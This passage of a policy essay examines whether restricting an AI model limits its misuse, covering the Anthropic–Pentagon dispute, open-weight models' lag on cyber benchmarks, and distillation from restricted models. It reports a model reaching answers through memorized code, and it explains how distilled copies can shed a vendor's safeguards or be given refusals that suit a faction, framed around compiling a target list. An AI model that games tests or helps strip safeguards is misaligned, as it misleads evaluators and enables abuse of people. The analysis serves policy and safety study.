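### Should the law or the vendor set the limit?

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders are accountable for military decisions and a private company isn't. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Axios reports that the department also argued that many cases fall into a grey area between ordinary intelligence work and mass surveillance, or between a weapon with some automation and an autonomous one, and that officers can't negotiate each of them with a supplier. On this view, the law and the military's own rules should decide how it uses the tools it buys.

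Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank that backed the Pentagon in court, made a milder version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He wrote that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a tool the military relies on creates uncertainty about whether the tool will work.

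Anthropic made separate arguments about autonomous weapons and surveillance. On weapons, it said that Claude wasn't reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. Anthropic is well placed to judge Claude's reliability, and the Pentagon can test it. On surveillance, it argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways existing law was not written to address, so something could be legal and still violate people's rights. Location data that an agency can buy on the open market is a plausible example, because a model can combine millions of records into a picture of one person's life. Amodei added that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and he offered several times to help it move to another vendor.

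The two sides were closer on the uses of the model than their language suggests. WFMD, a local radio station, reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's two exceptions would have mattered only in borderline cases, and the disagreement was about who decides those. By November, Michael was describing restrictions on battlefield management and weapons development, which went further than the two exceptions the district court found Anthropic had insisted on.

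An "any lawful use" clause is only as strict as the person who decides what is lawful, and for most military uses that person works for the department. The clause works well when the department's lawyers are independent, but a faction that controlled the legal office could satisfy it with a memo declaring a use lawful. Anthropic's exceptions would have put part of the decision outside the department, but as the first section noted, the company had no way to see whether the department kept to them.

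### What the courts changed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had excluded it under two statutes. The lawsuits had different results, but neither restored Claude to the Pentagon.

The designation challenged in the California case rested on a statute about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The district court suspended the designation on 26 March, along with the president's order to all agencies, and the government's purchasing agency put Anthropic back on its platform. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She permanently blocked the designation and Hegseth's order that contractors stop doing any business with the company. She wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

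The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned a procurement law that covers the risk of manipulation by "any person". On 8 April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed the harm to one company against having judges manage military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority read "manipulate" to include the way Anthropic had trained Claude, so the company's motives made no difference. It also found it reasonable to fear that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe.

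On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

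Neither ruling slowed the replacement, but both affect how much a vendor stands to lose by refusing. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most about $100 million a year. That was under 1% of the $14 billion in annual revenue the company was projecting in February, and Harris and Cho report that the figure had passed $47 billion by May. Hegseth's ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors was a far bigger threat, since many of Anthropic's customers also sell to the Pentagon. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If the California ruling stands, a vendor that refuses the government's terms risks losing the government's business, but probably not its other customers. If the appeals ruling also stands, a department can treat the refusal itself as a security risk and remove the vendor's products from its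 contractors' military work. A vendor with less revenue outside government might well accept the government's terms.

### A faction without a department behind it

Most of the 220 days went on work that a faction wanting one target list could skip, such as retraining thousands of users, reconnecting Maven and clearing eight suppliers. If the faction already had the data, it could use any sufficiently capable model with a chat window, so the closer comparison is the hours it took to sign a replacement vendor.

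For a targeting system on the scale of Maven, a small group plotting to switch vendors would probably take longer than the Pentagon did. The Pentagon had contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, its own security testers, and the authority to order every part of the department to change suppliers by a fixed date. It could also work in public, while a small group would have to get the same engineers, clearances and network access without explaining why. The plot would also attract some of the attention that the open dispute did, when 15 briefs were filed in support of Anthropic, one of them by employees of OpenAI and Google, and reporters followed the removal for months.

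A faction led by the head of the department would have the budget and authority to change vendors, and it could present the change as an ordinary procurement dispute over lawful use. A refusal by the only vendor on the classified networks might have delayed such a faction by 7 to 19 weeks, the time it took to clear a substitute, but only if the refusal had stopped the model from working. Because the limit was a contract term, it caused no delay that outsiders could observe.

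The next refusal will probably cause less delay, because the Pentagon has already signed the contracts and, according to Michael, has cleared several models and moved the work.

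## How quickly do rival and open models catch up with a restricted one?

The Pentagon could replace Claude because other vendors already had models that could do most of the same work. When only one model can do a task, restricting it makes that capability harder to get, but only until another model can do the task about as well.

The time to catch up should be measured separately for rival vendors' models and open-weight models, because a rival vendor still applies its own limits, while an open-weight model runs without any vendor's supervision.

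### What a combined index shows

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines each model's results on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and no later model has led for much more than three months. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

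Seven weeks is only a rough guide to how long a faction would wait for a rival model. Some new leaders came from the same vendor as the old one, as when OpenAI's o1 followed its o1-mini, and these don't help a faction which that vendor has refused. But a rival's model can be good enough long before it takes the lead. In Epoch's table from May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score within about half a point of one another, and all three came out within two months. A rival model of equal general ability is therefore often available almost immediately.

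Open-weight models take longer to catch up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This rule is lenient, since the open model counts as level if it beats the older one in just 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch finds the frontier has gained since September 2024.

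Epoch gives two reasons why even these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers who run open models through outside hosting companies may get worse results than the models can achieve, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

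### What simulated attacks show

Combined indices average over skills that a faction may not need. Government testers have built their own tasks for one dangerous skill, hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, graded from those a technically trained novice could do to those that need ten years' experience. It also uses ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

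In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The newer range somewhat understates DeepSeek's lag. On the test "The Last Ones", V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been at the frontier for hacking, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on that test.

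GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, shows how much the answer depends on the test. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rates it level with different models for hacking and for overall ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds a shorter lag than either government body did.

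| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it roughly equals | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Combined hacking score (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Combined overall score (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

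The lag was longest on the task that most resembles a real operation. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, suggests in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalize less well than closed ones. AISI is more cautious and calls the ranges weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

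AISI also warns that its results cover only hacking and that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". The results also don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual-reasoning test about assembling furniture. None of these organizations has published a lag for compiling a list of people to arrest.

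### How long did Mythos Preview stay ahead?

Mythos Preview is a good test of the useful-life measure because Anthropic restricted it from the start, and testers have run it and its rivals on the same cyber range, "The Last Ones". In April 2026 it completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and in AISI's first test it completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On AISI's expert-level narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, at 71.4% against 68.6%.

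GPT-5.5 had reached 3 of 10 by the time of AISI's 13 May report, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which could not open AISI's own page to check the figure. If the figure is right, GPT-5.5 matched the April score of the restricted model, Mythos Preview, within about three weeks of going on the market. But by then Mythos Preview had reached 6 of 10.

A faction couldn't necessarily have used GPT-5.5 in this way. CAISI tests GPT-5.5's capabilities with the vendor's system-level safeguards turned off, but the public version has them on. If GPT-5.5 matches a capability in the laboratory, Anthropic's restriction on its own model therefore stops being useful only against someone who can also get past OpenAI's safeguards.

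Kimi K3, released on 16 July by Moonshot AI in Beijing, was the first open-weight model to finish the range. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records one complete attack in 10 attempts. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later published the weights. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since a model that succeeded 30% of the time would still finish one or none in ten about 15% of the time. But the other results suggest a real gap between Kimi K3 and the best models. It got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. On ExploitBench, a test of writing code that attacks known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, it gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20.

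Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced it in mid-August and held back its weights for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. When Anthropic then ran ExploitBench itself, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). On this one test, an open-weight model took less than five months to nearly match Mythos Preview. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

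Anthropic sells a competing product and argues for safeguards that open-weight models lack, so its comparison needs an independent check. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, published by Epoch in October, combined many hacking tests and placed GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was public. The six-to-seven-month lag is the newest figure for hacking and is at the upper end of AISI's July range. Anthropic's and Epoch's findings can both be right, because GLM-5.3 could be level on ExploitBench and behind on the other tests.

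Z.ai acknowledges that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and verifying flaws than at complete operations, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Nobody seems to have published a test in which an open-weight model finishes "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, though GLM-5.3 may not have had a public run on it. By that strict measure, open-weight models had not been shown to catch up by early December, about eight months after Mythos Preview's first result.

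Average lags predict the next case poorly because progress comes in jumps. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. About two months after GLM-5.2, the ExploitBench score Z.ai reported for its best model had risen from 24.4% to 54.4%. Distillation may explain part of such gains. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* interprets Kimi K3's results as support for a US accusation that Moonshot distilled from Anthropic.

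### When is a close score a substitute?

Two models with similar scores on an easy test can differ widely on a hard one. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9% on graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. Memorized material can also raise a score. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test by Irregular of finding flaws in open-source code, in which code that GLM-5.3 had memorized contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorized code.

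Reliability matters most when the faction gets only one try. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven, provided that failures have no consequences. That condition holds on AISI's range, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, but on a guarded network the first failure might end the plot. A faction compiling a target list can run the model again, check the names against other records and live with some mistakes, so a less reliable model may be good enough for that task.

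A weaker model can also be a good enough substitute for the restricted one. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3, which it had just placed six to seven months behind, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Ranking a few thousand people from location data and social media posts is probably much easier for a model than producing those attacks. If an open-weight model could already do the ranking when the restricted model came out, the restriction was never useful for that task.

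Hardware adds some delay. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Park, 2026, *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*). At one byte each, holding them would take about 20 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. But a faction can rent such chips, as CAISI did to run GLM-5.2, and running the models is cheap. AISI estimates that a full attempt at its range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. The need for large machines also declines over time, since Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year or less. A faction would therefore probably find it harder to keep its work secret than to pay for it.

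A lead of a few months still matters if the plot is short. If an open-weight model of equal ability arrives five months after the restricted one, a faction that starts on the day of release and has to act before an election three months later gets no help from open models. A faction that starts in the fourth month has to wait only one month. Moving a system as large as Maven to the new model could take longer than waiting for that model to arrive, as the Pentagon's seven months suggest.

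The value of a lead also depends on whether the task gets harder over time. Producing a target list stays about equally difficult, so once an open-weight model can do it, restricting better models no longer prevents it. Breaking into a defended network gets harder as defenders improve, and the defenders may have access to the restricted model. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software while few others had a comparable model. For tasks of this kind, a six-month lag can bring a permanent benefit, as long as defenders keep using each new lead.

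The newest restricted models may have capabilities that no other model has matched yet. In that case, we can measure only how long the restriction has been useful so far. Outsiders may not even know that such a model exists, because Epoch's index includes only models with enough public test results.

### A test for one task

To show that two models are substitutes for a high-consequence task, testers would have to give them the task itself, not a benchmark that resembles it. High index scores are a weak guide to performance on real tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch gave six models, including the two that lead its index, real work from its own staff, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

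For the target list, testers could invent records for a whole city, plant known organizers in them, and count how many organizers each system finds and how many bystanders it names. Each system would get the same records, the same few technicians and the same deadline that a faction would have. Testers should leave the safeguards on a rival vendor's model, because a faction would have to use it that way. They should give little weight to an open-weight model's refusals, since a faction could train them away.

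The testers would then need to decide in advance how much worse a substitute may be, and run enough attempts to detect a difference of that size. If the restricted model succeeds 60% of the time and the limit is 10 percentage points, testers would need about 300 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of showing that an equally good rival is within the limit. AISI made ten attempts per model on its range. At AISI's estimated prices, 300 attempts would cost about $14,000 with GLM-5.2 and $25,000 with Claude Opus 4.5, which a government could easily afford.

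The same technicians should also try the task with ordinary database software and no AI model. If they do nearly as well, a faction doesn't need the restricted model or a substitute for it.

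## What does distillation copy from a restricted model, and what does it leave behind?

A faction that can't find a willing vendor, and can't wait for an open-weight model to catch up, could try to build a substitute by distillation, which means training a student model on the restricted model's outputs. Whether this gets around the restriction depends on how much of the restricted model's ability the student acquires, and on whether it also acquires that model's limits.

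### Learning from probabilities

Distillation began as a way to make a developer's own models cheaper to run. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), by three Google researchers, described the classic version, which transfers the skill of a large, slow network (the teacher) to a small one (the student). For example, a teacher that recognizes handwritten digits assigns a probability to each of the ten digits. The label on a training image gives only the right digit, but the teacher's probabilities also show which wrong digits it rated most likely, so the student can learn which shapes resemble each other.

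A good teacher is nearly certain of its answers, so the near misses get probabilities close to zero and hardly affect the student. The Google researchers therefore divided all the scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them. If z_i is the teacher's score for option i, its softened probability is:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With scores of 5, 3 and 1 for three options, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. A temperature of 4 gives 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%, so the less likely options now count for something. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make this loss as small as possible:

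loss = −w × T² × Σ_i p_i log q_i − (1 − w) × log s_c

Here q_i is the student's probability for option i, softened with the same T, and s_c is its unsoftened probability for the correct option c. The first term is smallest when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's. The second rewards getting the right answer, and w sets the balance between the two. The factor T² compensates for softening, which reduces the first term's effect on the student's weights by about that factor.

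The large network, used as the teacher, made 67 errors on 10,000 test images. A small network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when trained to match the teacher. In another run, the small network's training images included no 3s. After one setting was corrected, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits contained information about what a 3 looks like.

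### Learning from answers and grades

Outsiders can rarely use this version of distillation, because it needs the teacher's probability for every option at every step. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, often choosing from more than 100,000. Customers using a vendor's interface get the finished text and, with some models, the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. They don't get the weights or the training data. Many vendors also show only a summary of the reasoning that newer models write out before they answer.

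Developers who distil somebody else's language model therefore mostly train the student on written answers. If t_1, t_2 and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the loss is:

loss = −Σ_k log q(t_k, given the prompt and the tokens before it)

where q is the student's probability. Training makes the teacher's answer more and more likely to come from the student. Each token is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, so text carries much less information per word than the full list would. In the example above, the third option would turn up about once in 63 draws. But text is easy to collect, and engineers can throw out the bad answers before training.

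*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and describes a small distillation project. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

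The teacher can also grade the student's work. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning adjusts the student's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A grade can be a few tokens long, so it costs little, and the student doesn't have to imitate the teacher's wording. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude this way. Anthropic says distillers also use a strong model to write the tens of thousands of practice tasks that reinforcement learning needs.

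A teacher model's reasoning is more valuable to a distiller than its conclusions, because the student model can learn a method from it. Anthropic caught DeepSeek asking Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind completed answers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes such requests as a way of extracting reasoning that the provider never meant to sell. But the distiller gets an account written after the fact, which may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

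Distillation transfers skills better than knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but on tests of tasks that the training answers barely covered, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. Those models were small by today's standards, and later work with stronger models has had better results. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by a Google model. After 26 minutes of training on 16 data-centre chips, it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The Qwen model already knew a great deal of mathematics, so the examples may mainly have taught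 it to reason for longer before answering.

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told senators in April that distillation can't steal a whole model (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). It can only help with parts of training one, mostly by supplying training data, so the distiller still needs a base model, computing power and a capable team.

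### What would 16 million answers cost?

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the developers had reached the model through resellers that ran large networks of accounts, including one network with more than 20,000 accounts at once.

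Anthropic didn't publish what the developers paid, so the last column below is an estimate based on an assumed 2,000 tokens per answer and a price of $20 per million tokens.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after | Cost of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewriting politically sensitive questions | $6,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | $136,000 |
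| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | $520,000 |

For about 16 million answers, that comes to 32 billion tokens and $640,000, not counting the cost of training a model on them. The true figure could be several times higher, because vendors also charge for input text, and a coding agent sends the same files repeatedly. If each exchange cost as much as 20,000 tokens of output, the bill would be $6.4 million. The true figure could also be lower. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a grey market that resells access at a fraction of the official price, and AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* mentions premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers.

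Training on the answers takes little extra compute if the developer already has a base model. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the 32 billion tokens of answers are about 0.2% of that. A faction could download a base model for free and would want only one skill. The Shanghai project used 10,750 examples, and that many answers would cost $430 at the assumed prices. Neither money nor the need for many accounts would be much of an obstacle. Anthropic's figures imply an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy office worker could produce in a few months.

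Anthropic says it traced each campaign to its developer with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and signs in the infrastructure. It also says that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the attribution, and Anthropic competes with all three developers.

Seven months later the US government made a broader accusation. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* lists 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly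 used. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of 2026.

The agencies gave no total that could be compared with Anthropic's. They wrote that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing had ordered it. SecureWorld notes that the advisory offers no direct evidence for the inference about awareness.

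China rejected the accusation the next day. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson called it baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American companies that distil Chinese models (translated in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, 2026). This defends distillation more than it denies that the accused companies did it. According to a Wall Street Journal guide reprinted by the Hindustan Times, those companies haven't directly denied distilling either.

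### How much of the catching up is copying?

The scale of the copying doesn't show how much it helped. The agencies believe it helped a great deal, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. In July, an Anthropic executive said distillation had cut China's lag from 12–18 months to roughly 6–9. If that is right, copying gives a faction that relies on open-weight models each new capability six to nine months earlier. The Journal's guide gives no method for this estimate, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in it.

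Toner thinks distillation provides at least some benefit but is unlikely to be "the sole—or even primary—factor". Her other explanations include innovation by Chinese engineers and the theft of trade secrets by hackers and employees. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive and former government adviser, says distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent advances. His view deserves some extra weight because his employer is among the companies complaining about distillation. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters much the same.

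Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, became the test case. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it on data from Claude Fable 5, while Moonshot attributes the model's performance to its own changes to the architecture. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that Kimi K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute thought Moonshot had too little time to generate the data, train a model and release it, because Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, about two weeks before Kimi K3 came out. Dir.bg's *Разследване*, a Bulgarian report, relays his argument from TechCrunch.

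Hancock's argument rules out a Kimi K3 built mainly on Fable, but not a late round of training on Fable's answers. A lab can start using a new model quickly, as MiniMax did when it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Moonshot had also used earlier Claude models for much longer. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi writes that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but was far from the only factor, and he thinks the model's size explains many of its gains.

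Release dates also weaken the agencies' claim that V3's $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it leaves out the data DeepSeek acquired through distillation. V3 came out in December 2024, before most of the models that SecureWorld lists as DeepSeek's targets, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, existed. Those models could have contributed only to the updated versions that DeepSeek released in 2025. The fees wouldn't have changed the figure much either, since ten billion tokens at $20 per million cost $200,000, under 4% of $5.6 million. The larger omission is the research that went into the teacher models and V3 itself. DeepSeek reported that the figure covered only the final training run.

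Part of the disagreement comes from treating training as one process. Developers first pretrain a model on trillions of tokens, which gives it its general ability and takes most of the computing power, and then post-train it for particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagship models. Limits on computing power affect pretraining more. Distillation could therefore be central to how companies teach their models to code or use tools, as the agencies claim, and still explain only a modest share of what those models can do.

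The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and that one person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If losing access to another model's answers delayed GLM-5.5, those answers were contributing to its development. But this explanation comes from a single anonymous source, and new US limits on renting chips abroad threaten to delay the model further. In the same month, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an older base, and said that it matched models about three times its size.

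Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard for outsiders to measure. A clean test would mean training the same model with and without the American models' answers, and only the accused companies have the data to do that.

For a faction, the national question matters less than which stage of training distillation helps with. Post-training is the stage a small group could afford, if someone else has already published a good base model. For the target list, the open model may not need a teacher model.

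### Does the copy inherit the gate?

Distillation leaves behind the sign-off software and the vendor's monitors, logs and usage policy, because none of them appear in the answers the student model learns from. The usage policy binds the customer who accepted it, but not anyone who later downloads the student.

Distillation can copy trained refusals, because a student trained on answers that include the teacher's refusals learns to refuse similar requests. Gudibande and colleagues found a similar effect in 2023, when their student models became markedly less toxic than the models they started from because they imitated ChatGPT's behavior as well as its style. A developer who doesn't want the refusals can leave them out of the training data.

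Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, but it doesn't report a measurement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also claimed in an April memo that distillation can strip away guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Other researchers have tested models, and their results mostly support these claims.

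*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama with a student model that DeepSeek had made by training that Llama on the reasoning of its own R1 model. The student did worse on safety tests, so distillation can weaken refusals that the student already had. The cause may be that R1 itself refuses too little, or it may be the extra training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless.

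Tests show that DeepSeek's main models have weak refusals, but they can't show that distillation is the cause. For Cisco's *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (early 2025), Kassianik and Karbasi tried 50 harmful requests with an automated jailbreak. R1 complied with all of them and OpenAI's o1-preview with 26%. Llama 3.1 405B, which is not alleged to be a copy, complied with 96%. In September 2025, CAISI reported that the later R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

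The 2026 results described earlier are less uniform. DeepSeek V3.2 refused almost none of the biology prompts and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused almost all of them, though the agencies accuse both companies of distilling from American models. Whether a model refuses seems to depend more on what its developer does after distillation than on whether the developer distilled at all.

A developer can also use the teacher to train its own model to refuse different requests. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that Chinese models refuse more political requests when the requests concern places in China. A faction could likewise keep the skill and replace the refusals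 with ones that suit it, for instance by making a model that will list the opposition's organizers but won't discuss the faction's own members.

A student model can't directly copy answers that the vendor withholds. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) support this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They took small models that had learned to suppress an ability, such as one kind of arithmetic, and trained new models from scratch on their outputs. The new models learned the visible behaviour but not the suppressed ability. Few real distillers start from scratch, though, and a large open-weight model may already have the restricted ability. Training on permitted answers can also improve a student's performance on related tasks that the vendor blocks, so withholding answers reduces leakage but doesn't stop it.

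The target list is a hard case for that reason. The gate can block every finished list, but a model uses all the component skills in ordinary office work: matching records, judging who is influential and summarizing a person's movements. Data analysis was among the abilities Moonshot sought from Claude.

### Can a hidden loyalty pass to the student?

A vendor deliberately puts a gate on a model, whereas a secret loyalty, as Forethought describes it, is a trait that somebody hides in the model. Distillation might copy that trait without anybody noticing. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that this can happen under one important condition.

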